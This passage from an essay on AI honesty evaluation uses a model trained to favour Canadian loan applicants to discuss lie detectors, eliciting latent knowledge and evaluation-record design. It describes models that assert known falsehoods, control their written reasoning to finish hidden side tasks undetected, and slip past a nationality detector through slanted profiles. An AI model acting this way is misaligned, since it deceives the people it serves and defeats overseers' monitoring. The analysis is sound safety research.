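*Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes a detector, Jev, that reads five neutral answers from a model and a statement the model made under pressure, then estimates whether the statement is a lie. On three parts of MASK, Jev ranked a random lie above a random honest statement between 94.6% and 99.3% of the time, though all the statements came from one small model. Many of its remaining errors concerned what counts as an assertion. In one case, a user's draft stated that George Washington Carver is best known for inventing peanut butter, and the model continued the draft. Jev treated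 this as asserting the claim, but the reference judge didn't. It is similarly doubtful whether the loan model's analyses count as assertions, because it wrote them in the role of a loan officer and in a format its instructions required.

The Jev researchers also used a separate test, DeceptionBench, in which a model may have a deceptive goal. The detector's score rose from 0.926 to 0.976 when it was given the goal, and then adding the true answer raised the score by only another 0.003. Without the goal, the detector couldn't recognise evasive answers as deceptive. Someone reading the loan model's analyses is in much the same position, because the omission of nationality may or may not serve a purpose.

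### Rules that the model can't report

MASK would probably give the loan model a good score for honesty. If the model has no access to its rule, it will probably deny that nationality affects its recommendations, both in answer to every neutral question and when a regulator's inquiry gives it a reason to deny it. Because the denials match, MASK would count the model as honest but inaccurate. If the model's neutral answers vary, MASK would count it as having no consistent belief, and therefore as not lying. MASK would detect a lie only if the model admitted the preference when asked neutrally and denied it under pressure, so it would miss a model that conceals its rule even when nothing is at stake.

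The test doesn't cover the loan model's analyses themselves. Ren and colleagues deliberately measure false statements and exclude deception by omission, and the analyses don't deny that nationality matters.

Reading the stated reasoning wouldn't solve the problem. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* also reports results on another benchmark, DeceptionBench, which uses a model's chain of thought to evaluate its behaviour. This can expose a model that plans a deception in writing. One of the models tested was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model that the loan researchers trained. After their training, its chain of thought wouldn't mention nationality, so a judge would have nothing on that point to compare with its answer.

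A tester could instead infer the model's belief from what it does, but a belief inferred this way supports a charge of lying only if the model can also use it elsewhere, for instance to advise the two passport holders on which nationality to enter. Without that condition, the tester would conclude from the 2,000 recommendations that the model "believes" it should approve Canadians and lies whenever it denies this. By the same reasoning, the clerk who is sincerely surprised by an auditor's figures would be lying too.

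A mismatch between a model's belief and its statement can easily look like a lie. When GPT-4o guesses the hidden function, its immediate answer for f(5) might be 12 and its answer after reasoning 9. If the first counts as its belief and the second as its statement, the two conflict, but nobody would say GPT-4o was trying to deceive anyone. Ren and colleagues build the intention to deceive into their scenarios and don't test for it separately, so their comparison works only where the scenario gives the model a plausible motive to deceive.

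### Training a model to report what it knows

Developers might train a model to give honest answers instead of trying to catch dishonest ones. This is hardest when the model knows things that its developers can't check. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called this problem "eliciting latent knowledge", where "latent" means hidden from the people asking.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem mathematically. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the model's own best guess. Let Y be the fact in question and o what the model has observed. The answer y is honest if

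Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | o) for every other possible answer y′,

where the probabilities come from the model's own picture of the world. A football referee might rely on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When he repeats one of their rare mistakes, he is honest but not truthful.

Friedl and colleagues prove that honest answers and correct answers coincide for a model that is capable enough and has enough information, because its best guesses are then correct. This suggests that developers could train honesty by rewarding correct answers, but doing so is difficult when the questions are too hard for them to mark.

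Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's verdicts, all of which are correct. The model might learn to say whether the code works, or to say what the engineer would say about it. Both policies get perfect scores in training. They differ only when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, in which case a model following the second policy would call the code correct. Friedl and colleagues call such a model an evaluation simulator.

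Their impossibility theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess.
- Its guesses are always right in training but wrong in some situation outside it.
- The training method is indifferent between models that perform equally well in training, so it does nothing to favour the honest one.

Under these assumptions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest model, and no amount of correct feedback on the model's behaviour can rule this out. A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes in training. If a model can learn the pattern in those mistakes, every fully capable model is an evaluation simulator in almost all the environments the theorem covers.

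The loan experiment resembles the second theorem. If we treat the labels as a bank's judgements about who will repay, their errors follow a very simple pattern, which the model learned to reproduce. But Qwen is far from fully capable in the theorem's sense, and its recommendations are dishonest by this definition only if they differed from its best guess about repayment.

The main theorem shows that training may go wrong, but not how often. Honest reporting might be easier to learn than simulating an evaluator, in which case ordinary training would usually produce it. Friedl and colleagues also suggest that developers could use interpretability methods to give feedback on what happens inside the model, rather than relying on behaviour alone. They assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which may not hold for very advanced systems.

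The theorem covers only questions about the value of a variable, such as which label an application received. "What do you base your recommendations on?" is a question about causes, which Friedl and colleagues leave for later work. But a more general result in the same paper applies to any training that can't distinguish between two goals, and it suggests the same worry. If auditors rewarded the loan model for admitting every bias they had found, a model that reported its actual biases and one that reported whatever auditors tend to notice would score equally well until there was a bias the auditors had missed. The same doubt applies to the confession module that Shenoy and colleagues trained on known habits, although it did reveal some habits it hadn't been trained on.

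### What developers publish

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports separately on the model's assertions and its written reasoning. Anthropic trains the model to follow the values in a published document, Claude's constitution. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its other recent models. Mythos 5.1 more often obeyed instructions to "assert claims it knows to be false" when it judged them fairly harmless.

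That wording implies that the model knows the truth and chooses when a falsehood matters. It suits a model that can state the truth in one setting and withhold it in another, but not the loan model, which has never shown that it can state its rule.

Anthropic reports its tests of written reasoning separately, under capabilities related to evading safeguards. In these tests, Mythos 5.1 was among the best of Anthropic's models at controlling what it writes in its extended thinking and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. Anthropic takes this as "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor". A model that can choose what appears in its reasoning could leave a factor out on purpose, so its omissions deserve more suspicion than the same omissions by Qwen. The ability alone doesn't show that the model uses it to hide anything.

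### Quasi-beliefs

Anthropic can test whether a model asserts what it "knows to be false" without first deciding whether models really know anything. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a vocabulary that makes this explicit. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour, by some suitable method, as that of something with the belief. Philosophers called interpretivists think believing consists only in this. Chalmers uses their definition without endorsing their theory, so saying that a model quasi-believes something leaves open whether it has real beliefs.

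Programmers already talk in a similar way. They say a model "thinks" it is writing code for Linux or for Windows, which affects the commands it will use, and they can check which one without settling whether the model thinks. Schwitzgebel's belief* has a similar purpose, but it leaves out only consciousness and keeps a list of conditions that a model has to meet.

MASK (Ren et al.) defines a model's belief by its consistent answers to neutral questions. A sceptic about model beliefs can therefore read the lying rates it reports as how often a model contradicts a quasi-belief. Even on that reading, the rates are useful to someone choosing a model to write press releases.

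The proposal helps less with the loan model, because it is hard to say which belief the model's behaviour expresses. Its approvals fit a belief about repayment, a belief about the labels or a mere preference, and calling these quasi-beliefs or a quasi-preference doesn't help us choose between them. Its verdicts also conflict with its analyses, which suggest that it weighs people's finances. Chalmers allows that models may lack quasi-beliefs in areas where their behaviour is inconsistent, but thinks the term is still useful if they have a consistent core elsewhere. The loan model may therefore lack quasi-beliefs about its own reasons.

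Quasi-beliefs also can't settle questions of blame. A bank can decide to stop using the model once it has seen the approval rates. But if the rejected applicant asks whether the model lied to him, he presumably means a real lie, and the answer depends on the philosophical questions that Chalmers sets aside.

### An evaluation record for the loan model

An evaluator can avoid most of these disputes by recording separately what the model does, what its reasoning cites, what it answers when asked, and whether anything suggests that it is hiding something. The record below uses the results in *Do models say what they learn?*

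| Entry | Finding | Evidence and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Operative regularity | Approve Canadians, reject Americans | About 99.5% of recommendations on 2,000 new applications follow it. Nobody has tried other nationalities or applicants who plainly can't afford the loan. |
| What the reasoning verbalises | Income, expenses, job, education and age, but never nationality | Nationality appears in 43.9% of responses, typically in a recap of the applicant's details. The judge read responses one at a time, so it couldn't detect double standards. |
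| What the model says when asked directly | Not tested | This needs an open question and a choice between answers, with the untrained model and the reversed-label model for comparison. |
| Evidence of concealment | None so far | The scoring gave the model no incentive to hide its rule. Nobody has checked whether it cites nationality when it has nothing to lose. |

The first entry was easy to fill in because the researchers had planted the rule. For an ordinary model, an evaluator has to find the rule, for instance by changing one feature of an application at a time, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. They had a language model make the changes and instructed it to edit as little as possible and add no explanation.

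For the last entry, the loan researchers report a result that explains some of the model's omissions without any motive to conceal. Training tended to make the model cite the deciding attribute more often if, before training, it had been right more often when it did so, and less often if citing the attribute had gone with wrong answers. The changes were modest, and they are what one would expect if training simply strengthened whatever wording had accompanied a high score. Under the gender rule, the share of responses that mentioned gender rose from about 75% to about 98%, which would be odd if the model were learning to hide gender.

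An earlier experiment by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues would need a different fourth entry. Their model had to rewrite each applicant's profile without mentioning nationality, a rule enforced by a detector, and then decide from the rewritten profile alone. It learned to write flattering profiles for one nationality and unflattering ones for the other. This let it use nationality in its decisions despite the detector, which is some evidence of concealment, although training could have produced the same result in a model that didn't know what it was doing.

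A direct question could change the third entry of the loan model's record without changing the fourth. If the model answered that it ignores nationality, the evaluator should record a false denial, which could be a lie, a sincere error or text that expresses no belief. An easy follow-up is to tell the model to be honest and ask again. Ren and colleagues found that such an instruction raised the honesty score of Llama-2-7B, an old Meta model, by 12.2 percentage points. If the loan model then reported its preference, and the version trained on reversed labels reported the opposite one, the evaluator would have a reason to revise the fourth entry.
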